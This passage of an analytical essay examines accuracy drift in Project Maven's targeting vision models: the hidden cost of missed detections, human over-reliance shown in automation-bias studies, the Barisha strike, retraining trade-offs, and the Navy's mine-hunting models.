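A user's overall verdict is much less informative. Manson told Fresh Air that a senior commander using the Maven Smart System in 2023 gave it a C-plus. That grade covers the display, network and data feeds as well as the vision models, so it would be hard to tell from it whether any one model had got worse.

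### Why missed objects are harder to notice

All these accounts became public because someone noticed a problem and remembered it. If a model missed half the trucks in a district for a month and nobody noticed, there would be no account of it, so the record probably makes users look better at catching failures than they are.

A hypothetical example shows how missed vehicles and false detections look to an analyst. Suppose that 100 vehicles are in a district each day, and a model finds 80 of them and makes 20 false detections. After conditions change, the model might find only 30 vehicles and still make 20 false detections, or it might still find 80 vehicles but make 120 false detections.

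| | Before the change | Model finds fewer vehicles | Model makes more false detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles found | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| False detections | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Marks on the screen | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Share of marks that are correct | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Vehicles missed | 20 | 70 | 20 |

The analyst can count the marks on the screen and check whether each is correct, but the missed vehicles do not appear there. When the model starts finding fewer vehicles, the share of correct marks falls only from 80% to 60%, while the number of missed vehicles rises from 20 to 70.

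A fall from 80% to 60% in the share of correct marks is easy to overlook in daily work. An analyst who checks ten marks per shift would find six correct on average instead of eight, but by chance would still find eight or more in about one shift in six. The number of marks has also halved, which is more noticeable, but a quiet day on the roads could have the same effect.

If a model made so many false detections that the number of marks doubled and most were wrong, analysts would complain within hours, even though the model was finding as many vehicles as before. The volume of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how much a model is missing. False detections are not harmless, since somebody may fire at one, but they at least leave a mark that a careful person can check.

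Complaints about false detections can lead to more missed vehicles, because the obvious response is to raise the confidence cut-off. Suppose that doing so removes 100 of the 120 false detections and 40 of the 80 correct ones. Two-thirds of the remaining 60 marks are correct, so the analysts who asked for the change will be pleased, but the number of missed vehicles has tripled from 20 to 60.

Maven's users have had good reason to want fewer detections. *The AI that transformed American warfare* reports that long after the system was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten false detections for every square kilometer it assessed, or 4,000 in an area 20 km by 20 km. The review doesn't give the detection threshold behind this figure or the number of real objects the models missed at that threshold. Without the number of missed objects, we can't judge whether users should have wanted a stricter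 threshold or a looser one.

People can discover that the model missed a vehicle only if they learn of the vehicle without the model's help. In the invented district, two analysts could search one day's images with the model's marks switched off. Suppose they find 50 of the 100 vehicles. Before the change, the model would have marked about 40 of those 50. Afterwards, it would mark about 15, and the analysts would know that the drop was not due to fewer vehicles being present.

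The same comparison gives an estimate of how many vehicles there are in total. Ecologists use the method to count animals. It multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, so with 50 vehicles found by the analysts, 30 found by the model and 15 found by both, the estimate is

50 × 30 / 15 = 100.

The estimate is right only if the model's misses are unrelated to the analysts' misses. The model and the analysts both miss vehicles under thick camouflage nets, so the real total would be higher than 100 and the model's recall lower than estimated.

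A unit that can't spare anyone for a search could use what it learns by chance. Patrols, prisoners and intercepted radio messages occasionally reveal vehicles, and someone could check whether the model had marked each one. In this example, ten vehicles would be enough. If the unit investigated whenever the model had marked five or fewer of them, it would catch the fall in recall from 80% to 30% about 95% of the time, with a 3% chance of a false alarm. The result is rough because vehicles found this way may be unusual, for instance because they were moving or close to a road. It is still better than checking only the model's marks, which gives an analyst no information about missed vehicles.

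### Pressures on the person at the screen

People in a hurry can miss even a wrong mark in plain view. An NGA official gave Manson a figure of 5,000 targets a day, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. Many people share that work, so the figure doesn't measure how long anyone looks at a target. According to GZERO Media's (2026) summary, Manson thinks the process beneath commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. She may well be right, but outsiders can't confirm it unless the military publishes how long people spend on each decision.

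The best-known example is an officer, quoted in Kraus, who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media gives a more detailed account of what appears to be the same story. In that account, he was an Army artillery targeter who was skeptical at first but changed his mind, and he could see little of why the machine had flagged each target.

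A careful targeter would accept 95% of the suggestions if 95% were sound, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Long unbroken runs of acceptances are stronger evidence. If a fifth of the suggestions were wrong and the targeter caught them all, 20 acceptances in a row would happen only about 1% of the time. Supervisors may be able to look for such runs, because Manson told Hendrix that, according to people she spoke to, the system tags every piece of data and staff can trace it afterwards. But a log of acceptances and rejections covers only objects the model marked, so supervisors can't use it to find objects the model missed.

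People also have fewer chances to catch a mistake than they used to. In 2023 and 2024, developers of the Maven Smart System told Manson about a decision cycle that had humans at six points. The software replaced them at three of those points and made the person a supervisor at a fourth. A human commander still made the final decision to strike, but commanders see what the earlier steps pass along, which will not include a vehicle missed at the start.

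Many users also have little experience of the models going wrong. The number of users doubled between January and September 2026, so at least half of those in September had been using the system for less than nine months. Few of them can have been in the cell that watched the models fail in the snow in 2022, and the Army held its first week of instruction for future Maven trainers only in February 2026. There is also no Maven doctrine from which they could learn when to distrust the models. The confidence score can stay high when accuracy collapses, as it did in General Simpson's experiment, so a new user who reasonably relies on it may be misled.

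Sometimes the person who acts on a detection doesn't have the evidence needed to question it. Manson told Fresh Air about equipment that looked like an ordinary truck in the Ukrainians' own information. The Americans asked the Ukrainians to trust them and hit it, and it turned out to be a mobile missile launcher. She offered this successful strike as an example of the trust the two sides had built. She did not say whether a person or a model had recognized the launcher. If it was a model, and the model had drifted, the Ukrainians would have had no way to tell before they fired.

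### Experiments with unreliable aids

Psychologists were studying how people use imperfect automated aids long before Maven. Most of their participants were students or volunteers, and most experiments lasted hours, whereas an analyst may work with the same model for a year. The results are a reasonable guide to the mistakes people tend to make, but not to how often trained analysts make them.

The experiment closest to drift used a flight simulation. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants carried out several tasks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. People who only had to monitor the gauges did well.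 This is discouraging for a unit whose model has behaved the same way over the same desert for months, because its analysts have had the kind of experience that made participants worst at spotting failures, and they also have plenty of other work to do.

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, used a task much closer to Maven's. Students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and decided with the help of an automated aid whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. With an explanation, they trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

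This closely resembles what happened at Baledogle, where analysts abandoned the tool after seeing its errors and returned to it after a knowledgeable colleague had worked beside them. More than half of the detections were still wrong. The specialist's help may have made the analysts better at using a weak model, or only more willing to use it.

Telling people how reliable an aid is seems to help. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 participants use an aid to tell friendly soldiers from enemies in a simulation. The aid recognized friends by their transponders, so an answer of "unknown" could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder was broken. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told only half the participants what it was. Those who were told adjusted their decisions to the aid's reliability more appropriately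 than the rest.

When a model may have drifted, someone has to know its current accuracy. If a unit learns that 80% of its model's marks are correct, but that figure comes from desert tests, its analysts in the forest will adjust to a reliability the model no longer has. They might do better with no number at all. A figure from last week's sample of 36 marks would be much more useful to them than a precise one from last year.

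It also matters whether an aid only presents information or recommends what to do. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) describes a "sensor to shooter" simulation in which 18 people decided which targets to engage. When the aid was fairly reliable, its mistakes reduced people's accuracy more if it recommended decisions than if it only supplied information. When the aid was less reliable, its mistakes were harmful either way. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to let users inspect the raw data. For Maven, that would mean keeping the image next to the mark and giving users enough time to look at it.

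In a more recent study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge whether people in a simulated drone mission were enemies or civilians, and whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases and performed substantially worse. Most did not behave as if they had noticed that the robot's advice was worthless. Volunteers in a simulation may give way more easily than officers who have to answer for a real strike.

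Knowing something about AI doesn't reliably keep people from over-relying on it either. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an identification task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, and those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-rely on it. The effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course on Maven could leave them more trusting than before. That is an inference from a survey of the general public, and a course built around the model's failures might work differently.

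Missed objects are probably easier to catch in the Fort Sill laboratory task than in Maven's, because the students had to judge every slide and so looked at each one. An analyst searching hundreds of square kilometers may look only where the model has put a mark, and nothing prompts them to check the rest.

### When the model saw more than people did

Maven's supporters also have examples of an algorithm finding something that people had missed or were slow to see. These cases matter because people miss a great deal, and a tool that catches some of it can save lives even if it makes many mistakes.

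The earliest case is the man in the bushes in Somalia. Manson told Hendrix that until then, even the specialist who was supposed to promote Maven had thought it would never work. On Texas Public Radio, she said that the AI had detected someone hiding "quicker than a human did", which leaves open whether the analysts would have found the man a few seconds later.

It's also hard to know how much credit the model deserves. An algorithm that marks nearly everything in view will eventually mark a bush with a man in it. We would need to know how many empty bushes it had marked that night. Three would make the find impressive, but 300 would make it mostly luck and justify the analysts' annoyance. Still, checking an empty bush during a raid takes only seconds, and missing a hidden gunman can get someone killed, so even a poor detector might have been useful there.

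In the second story, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when a man walked into view. In *The AI that transformed American warfare*, he is a shepherd, and an analyst noticed him after 40 seconds. The team later tested Maven on the same video, and it detected him in less than a second. On Texas Public Radio, Manson called him a farmer crossing a field and said that the AI had detected him very quickly, that people had taken about 40 seconds to notice him, and that they had called off the strike in time. A listener would think from this that the AI had helped save him.

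I think the review's version is more likely to be right, because it is more specific and draws on the book. If so, the analyst saved the man's life, and Maven was used only in a replay. The replay is still good evidence that people can overlook someone in plain view for 40 seconds, even when they are presumably looking hard.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the model, because the team chose a video on which an analyst had done badly, and that was bound to favor the software. A fair test would also include videos in which the analyst saw a person immediately and the model did not.

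Detecting someone in less than a second is also easier than it sounds. Video at 30 frames per second gives a model 30 chances in the first second. If it found the man in only one frame in ten, and each frame were independent, it would have a 96% probability of marking him at least once in that second. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so the true probability would be lower, but a single brief mark would count as a detection in the replay. Analysts at Baledogle found this kind of flicker so distracting that they turned the software off.

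Manson also said that the AI could sometimes pick out Marines during battle quickly enough to confirm that they were safe before a missile strike on the enemy. This use depends on recall, because the dangerous error is missing a Marine. If the model finds each Marine 80% of the time, independently of the others, it has about an 11% chance of finding all ten in a group. Presumably the people calling in the missile had other ways to count their own troops. If they ever relied on the model's marks alone, drift could cause it to miss Marines and make the area look safe to strike.

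On 26 October 2019, Maven marked a van carrying three men near Barisha, Syria. Most US surveillance was directed at Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound, and according to Shabibi, people had missed the van. The strike that followed killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and maimed Barakat Ahmad Barakat, whom they were driving home.

Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. An earlier NPR investigation, *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), doesn't mention AI. It relies on a confidential Pentagon report of June 2020, which NPR obtained by suing. According to that report, troops saw the van at 11:26 p.m. as it approached an intersection where US forces had just fought combatants. They watched it turn towards the compound, with ground troops about 344 meters ahead, and drive 165 meters. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning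 shots across the road about 15 meters in front of the van, and then the van was hit.

The two accounts are compatible if Maven's mark drew attention to the van and the troops then watched it. But the van was driving towards the troops, so Maven may have let them see it only moments earlier than they would have anyway. The report suggests that they did not try to warn the van off until the last few seconds. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react to the warning shots on an unlit road.

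The Pentagon maintained that the men were combatants who had ignored the warning. The evidence for this is thin. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which would have indicated weapons on board, but the report was inconclusive about what they were. An official wrote in 2020 that nobody had fired from the van, contrary to initial reports. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex setting out the intelligence that the men were combatants, if such intelligence existed, but Central Command later found no record of such an annex.

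The Zomia Center, a nonprofit that advocates for civilian victims, has receipts showing that Barakat was taking olives to a press in the days before the strike. His account seems more believable to me. The Pentagon's second review was under way in 2024, according to Connecticut Public (2024). Its results have not been released.

Maven had marked the van correctly, so a better detector would not have prevented the strike. The military has made it hard for its own people to learn from what went wrong. If the official record is wrong, the next crew will learn from it that a van driving towards a raid is probably hostile. To check the record, someone would have had to talk to the survivor, and as far as NPR could establish, the Pentagon never contacted him.

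## Retraining and limiting a model that has drifted

A unit that knows its model has lost accuracy can take several measures within minutes or hours, while retraining takes days at best. The quick measures limit the harm the model does but do not improve it, so a unit will often apply them while the vendor prepares a new version. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Response | Time needed | Main cost |
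|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Minutes | The model still misses as much as before |
| Restrict the model to tested conditions | Minutes to hours | People have to search the excluded ground, or nobody does |
| Raise the confidence cut-off | Minutes | More missed objects |
| Switch to another model | Hours, if a suitable one exists | Somebody has to compare the models on new images |
| Retrain | Days to months | New labeled images, vendor time, and possible losses elsewhere |

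### Working with the model as it is

A warning helps most if it gives a condition and a number, for example that the model misses about half of the tanks over snow. Explaining why the model errs is not enough. In the Fort Sill experiment, such an explanation made students rely on their aid more, even when they shouldn't have.

Restricting the model is safer, provided analysts can search the excluded ground themselves. The map must then show which areas the model has searched, because unsearched and empty areas both appear unmarked. A restriction by region also goes out of date as the weather changes, and may exclude a valley where the snow has melted while allowing a ridge where snow fell last night.

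Raising the confidence cut-off immediately reduces false alarms on the screen, which makes it an appealing fix. The invented figures below are for a model searching snowy ground that contains 100 tanks.

| Cut-off | Tanks marked | Tanks missed | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 40 | 600 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 55 | 205 | 18% |
| 0.7 | 30 | 70 | 45 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 5 | 67% |

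Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.9 removes 595 false detections but also 50 real tanks. At ten seconds a mark, this saves an analyst about 1 hour 50 minutes of checking. Few commanders would accept that trade if the analyst had time to check every mark. The higher cut-off looks much better for a weapon that attacks whatever it detects, since each false detection could kill someone.

The best cut-off depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a candidate has probability p of being a tank, a missed tank costs M and a false mark costs F. Hiding the candidate costs p × M on average, and showing it costs (1 − p) × F. Showing it is better when

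p > F / (F + M).

The cut-off should be 1/21, or about 5%, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false mark, and about 95% if a false mark is 20 times as bad as a miss. After drift, lowering the cut-off may therefore be right for an analyst's screen, because real tanks get lower scores than before.

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, and drift can undo that calibration. If a model were as overconfident as General Simpson's experimental program, operators using the rule would see many marks that should have been hidden. A unit should therefore check a few dozen marks from each band of scores before it picks a new cut-off.

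Switching to another model makes sense if one already exists for similar conditions, but choosing among several models on a small sample is risky. Suppose a unit tests ten models on 36 labeled objects, and all ten are really 60% accurate. If their errors are unrelated, the best one will typically score about 73% by luck. Retesting that model on fresh images removes most of this overestimate.

### Retraining step by step

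Retraining starts with collecting images from the new conditions. Images in which the model marked something are the easiest to gather, but a set made only of these leaves out the tanks the model missed, which are the most useful training examples. To find those, somebody has to search a random selection of images by eye.

Moore distinguishes uncertainty caused by a lack of relevant data, which new images can reduce, from uncertainty inherent in the images, which they can't. Tanks in snow mostly pose the first problem, while tanks under a closed forest canopy mostly pose the second. Moore proposes training two extra models on the fielded model's errors to find where it is least certain, and collecting images there. The supporting results come from forecasts of river flow, so the method's value for finding tanks is still a guess.

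The second step is labeling. If two people each spend three minutes on every one of 2,000 image pieces, the job takes 200 hours, and 20 labelers could finish it in a ten-hour night. Rare objects take much longer to label because labelers must find them first. If one piece in 5,000 shows a certain launcher, collecting 200 examples requires looking through a million pieces, which takes about 1,400 hours at five seconds each.

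Retraining usually starts from the existing weights, because a model that already responds to edges and hull shapes needs fewer new examples than one trained from scratch. Moore calls this transfer learning. It does not guarantee that the model keeps the performance it gained in its original training, so Moore's claim that it allows this is too optimistic.

Before release, testers need labeled images from both the old and new conditions that were not used in training. They should set aside all images from certain places and days, because a random split would put nearly identical images of the same tank in both the training set and the test set.

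The vendor can then briefly run the new version beside the old one on live images before users rely on it. Getting software onto military systems used to cause much of the delay. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's first algorithms had to go onto older systems, with an enormous number of cybersecurity safeguards, before the military had cloud computing, and that the same rollout would be much easier now. The unit also needs a vendor that is still willing to do the work, and Maven lost one to Apple in 2020.

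### Why a model retrained for snow can get worse in the desert

A detector uses the same weights in every environment. Retraining it on snowy images adjusts those weights to reduce errors on snow, which can make the detector worse on sand unless the training set also includes sandy images.

A toy model with two weights shows the effect. It scores each object as one weight times the object's darkness plus the other times the sharpness of its straight edges, and marks any object that scores above 1.5. In this example, desert tanks are dark, with edges softened by dust. Tanks in snow are pale but sharp-edged, and rocks in snow are dark with few straight edges.

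| Object (darkness, edges) | Trained on desert: weights 2 and 1 | Retrained on snow only: 0.5 and 2.5 | Trained on both: 1 and 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in desert (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0, marked | 1.4, missed | 1.68, marked |
| Tank in snow (0.3, 0.6) | 1.2, missed | 1.65, marked | 1.62, marked |
| Rock in snow (0.9, 0.1) | 1.9, false detection | 0.7, unmarked | 1.12, unmarked |

Retraining on snowy images corrects both errors in the snow by moving weight from darkness to edges, but this also causes the desert tank's score to fall below the cut-off. A tester with only snowy images would miss this new error.

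The third pair of weights gets all three objects right, so the loss is avoidable here. The usual precaution is to mix stored desert images into each round of training, which is possible only if someone kept the images and their labels. If 95% of the training images show desert, the program gains little by getting the snow right, while a set that is 95% snow may make it worse on desert. Real networks have many more weights and can hold more patterns at once, but they are still sensitive to uneven coverage. Shaya's radar network got worse at ten vehicle types when the added images showed only the other 30.

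A program can instead keep separate desert and snow models and switch between them. Retraining one then cannot degrade the other, but the program has twice as many models to test and maintain, and something has to choose the right one for each image. That choice is hard in a mountain range with snow on the peaks and bare rock below.

### The repair in Ukraine

The best-documented repair of a drifted military model took place in early 2022, after the targeting cell supporting Ukraine found that its models failed on tanks and in snow. Manson told The Wire China that everything trained in the desert or in the Philippines quickly failed there.

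The Americans redirected satellites to collect more images, and the vendors retrained their algorithms on pictures of the Russian tank column on the route to Kyiv. Maven had only been training models on satellite photographs since about 2020, according to Kraus, so these models were probably less mature than the ones for drone video.

The Russian column made unusually good training material because each image could hold dozens of vehicles, and labelers could be nearly certain that anything on that road was a Russian military vehicle. But the examples were very similar, with vehicles lined up on a road in the same weeks and the same winter light. A model trained on them could learn to expect tanks in rows on roads, which would do little to help it detect a single tank at the edge of a wood.

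In Bateman and Manson, Manson describes the team retraining the algorithms overnight, but she told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both accounts are plausible, since one round of retraining could take a night and the repair could take many rounds. The scores began to climb, and by May the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly sending the Ukrainians points of interest, so the system took at most about three months to become useful. Retraining may not explain all of the improvement, because the corps also fixed technical faults and its staff gained practice.

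The repaired models kept making the false detections described earlier, and Manson told Hendrix that Maven "still wasn't good enough", although the system as a whole proved very helpful. Nobody has published a score for the models after retraining, or said whether they learned to tell a working tank from a wreck. That matters because Ukrainian forces sometimes fired within seconds of an American detection, according to Bateman and Manson, which left little time to check it.

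The season was also about to change. Images from February and March show snow, mud and bare trees, and by May the fields were green. A model tuned to the column would have needed new images within weeks.

### Where labeled images come from

Maven's team had to secure a supply of images before it could retrain its models. Manson told The Wire China that part of the team's achievement was persuading different military groups to let it collect a steady flow of new footage, for example from helicopters. A team that has to negotiate access after a model fails will lose days that faster training cannot recover.

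Labeling caused more trouble. After the unsuccessful experiment with volunteers from the services, the project hired a series of companies, with varying results. Manson says problems with labels persist.

The government now spends heavily on data labeling. In September 2024, NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, a labeling contract worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years, and named its Maven program as one of the users. In September 2025, NGA chose Enabled Intelligence, then a five-year-old company, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* reports that the firm specializes in labeling for classified systems and that NGA officials call the project the largest of its kind in the US government.

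The $708 million is a ceiling, so actual spending may be much lower. Spread evenly, it would allow about $101 million a year, which covers language processing, business software and other uses as well as Maven's vision models. The contract could shorten the second step of retraining, since cleared labelers will already be at work when a new theater opens, but they can't label images of it until those images have been collected.

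### The Navy's mine hunters

The clearest official claim of faster retraining comes from Project AMMO, which supplies detection models for the Navy's underwater drones. The drones map the seabed partly with side-scan sonar, which builds an image from the echoes of sound pulses. Models on board pick out possible mines, and sailors review the images. The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, began the work in 2022 over concerns that the models were inaccurate and slow to adapt, according to Verdict (2024).

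Drift under water resembles drift on land. In a 2024 Bloomberg story carried by gCaptain, Marine Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project, said that finding objects on a sandy floor is different from finding them on rock or among debris. Models also struggle near coasts. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, explains that the Navy's existing programs assume a uniform seabed with little marine life and confuse targets with clutter elsewhere.

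Ksiazek said that deploying an updated model used to take six months and now took less than a week. Part of the time saved came from sending the new model to the drone by remote link when the drone surfaced, so crews no longer had to take it out of the water. His colleague Alex Campbell said the technology had halved the time needed to search the seabed, with ten fewer sailors on each mission.

Other versions of the claim are less consistent. In June 2024 Domino Data Lab (2024), one of five companies on the project, announced that its platform had cut retraining "from months to weeks". By 2026 it was claiming days. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) quotes its chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, as saying that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". The company had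 reason to choose a flattering comparison, and Robinson's old figure of a year is twice the six months given in the same article.

A fast update also depends on having images to train on. Robinson did not say where pictures of Iranian mines on that seabed would come from, or whether the week included collecting and labeling them. A week is believable if the Navy already had the pictures, but if drones first had to find and photograph the mines, the hardest part would come before the week began.

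The Navy's first contracts for the project had a ceiling of $7.5 million, and Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported a further award that widened the work beyond mines. In April 2026, with the strait mined, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Stone reports that the software also lets the Navy monitor models in the field, identify failures and send corrections, so AMMO is the closest public example of a complete retraining cycle in military use. These accounts don't include the rate of false alarms or the share of mines missed, which matters far more than the time saved when clearing a shipping lane.

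### The first days of a war

Ukraine's column became training data because Russia had already invaded. The United States was not itself fighting, so it could spend weeks repairing the model. Manson told The Wire China that having algorithms adjusted to the terrain and the enemy's weapons is "mission-critical" in the opening days of a war, when the necessary images are scarcest.

In the Iran war, US forces struck about 6,000 targets within ten days, by Manson's estimate in Bateman and Manson. That was nearly half the total that Stanley gave for the first 38 days. If the vision models had drifted and a retrained version had taken ten days to arrive, all of those strikes would have come before it. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, has spoken of using large numbers of drones to hold off an invasion of Taiwan for a month. A repair as slow as the one in Ukraine might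 arrive after that month was over.

An enemy can also jam the links that carry new images home. Retraining on the drone would avoid this. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Department of Defense Successfully Deploys Commercial AI Solutions* (2024) describes a separate Navy project with models that can be retrained on deployed craft. Exercises, the last of them in Bahrain, provided a proof of concept, but the announcement gives no accuracy figures. A drone can't label the ships it failed to notice, so someone else has to supply those labels.

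Synthetic images could fill part of the gap before a war. Developers can render a tank in snow from any angle without waiting for winter. In one of the radar studies described earlier, training on simulated images worked slightly better for the T-72 than training on real images of a different T-72. Training on simulated bad weather also improved drone-image detectors in mixed weather, though the test images were simulated too. Synthetic images are a reasonable supplement, but developers need real images to check whether a model can recognize real tanks and not just rendered ones. Synthetic images also contain only what their makers thought to include, so they do little to prepare a model for an enemy's new decoy.

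Collecting images in advance is arguably the better main answer. Much of what went wrong in Ukraine was foreseeable. Satellites could have photographed Russian tank bases in any winter, and commercial companies published pictures of Russian forces massing near the border for months before the invasion. Poland, a NATO ally, had its own T-72s, which could have been photographed in snow. Collecting and labeling such images beforehand might have given the cell a model that, though imperfect, could recognize a tank.

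The effort to photograph Chinese ships, which began in 2023, applies this lesson, but accuracy still falls short after three years of collecting. Peacetime pictures show ships without battle damage, smoke or wartime disguise, and satellite photographs only partly show how a ship looks to a small boat's camera at the waterline.

Planners can't collect images of everything, and labeling images for wars that never happen is expensive. It would be cheaper to store images of many likely conflict regions in every season, label a small test set from each, and leave the rest unlabeled until a crisis approaches. Testing models on these sets would at least show where each model is unfit for use. Wartime changes would still require new images, so a targeting cell would need some analysts to search and label the first days' images by eye, when commanders most want those analysts on other work.
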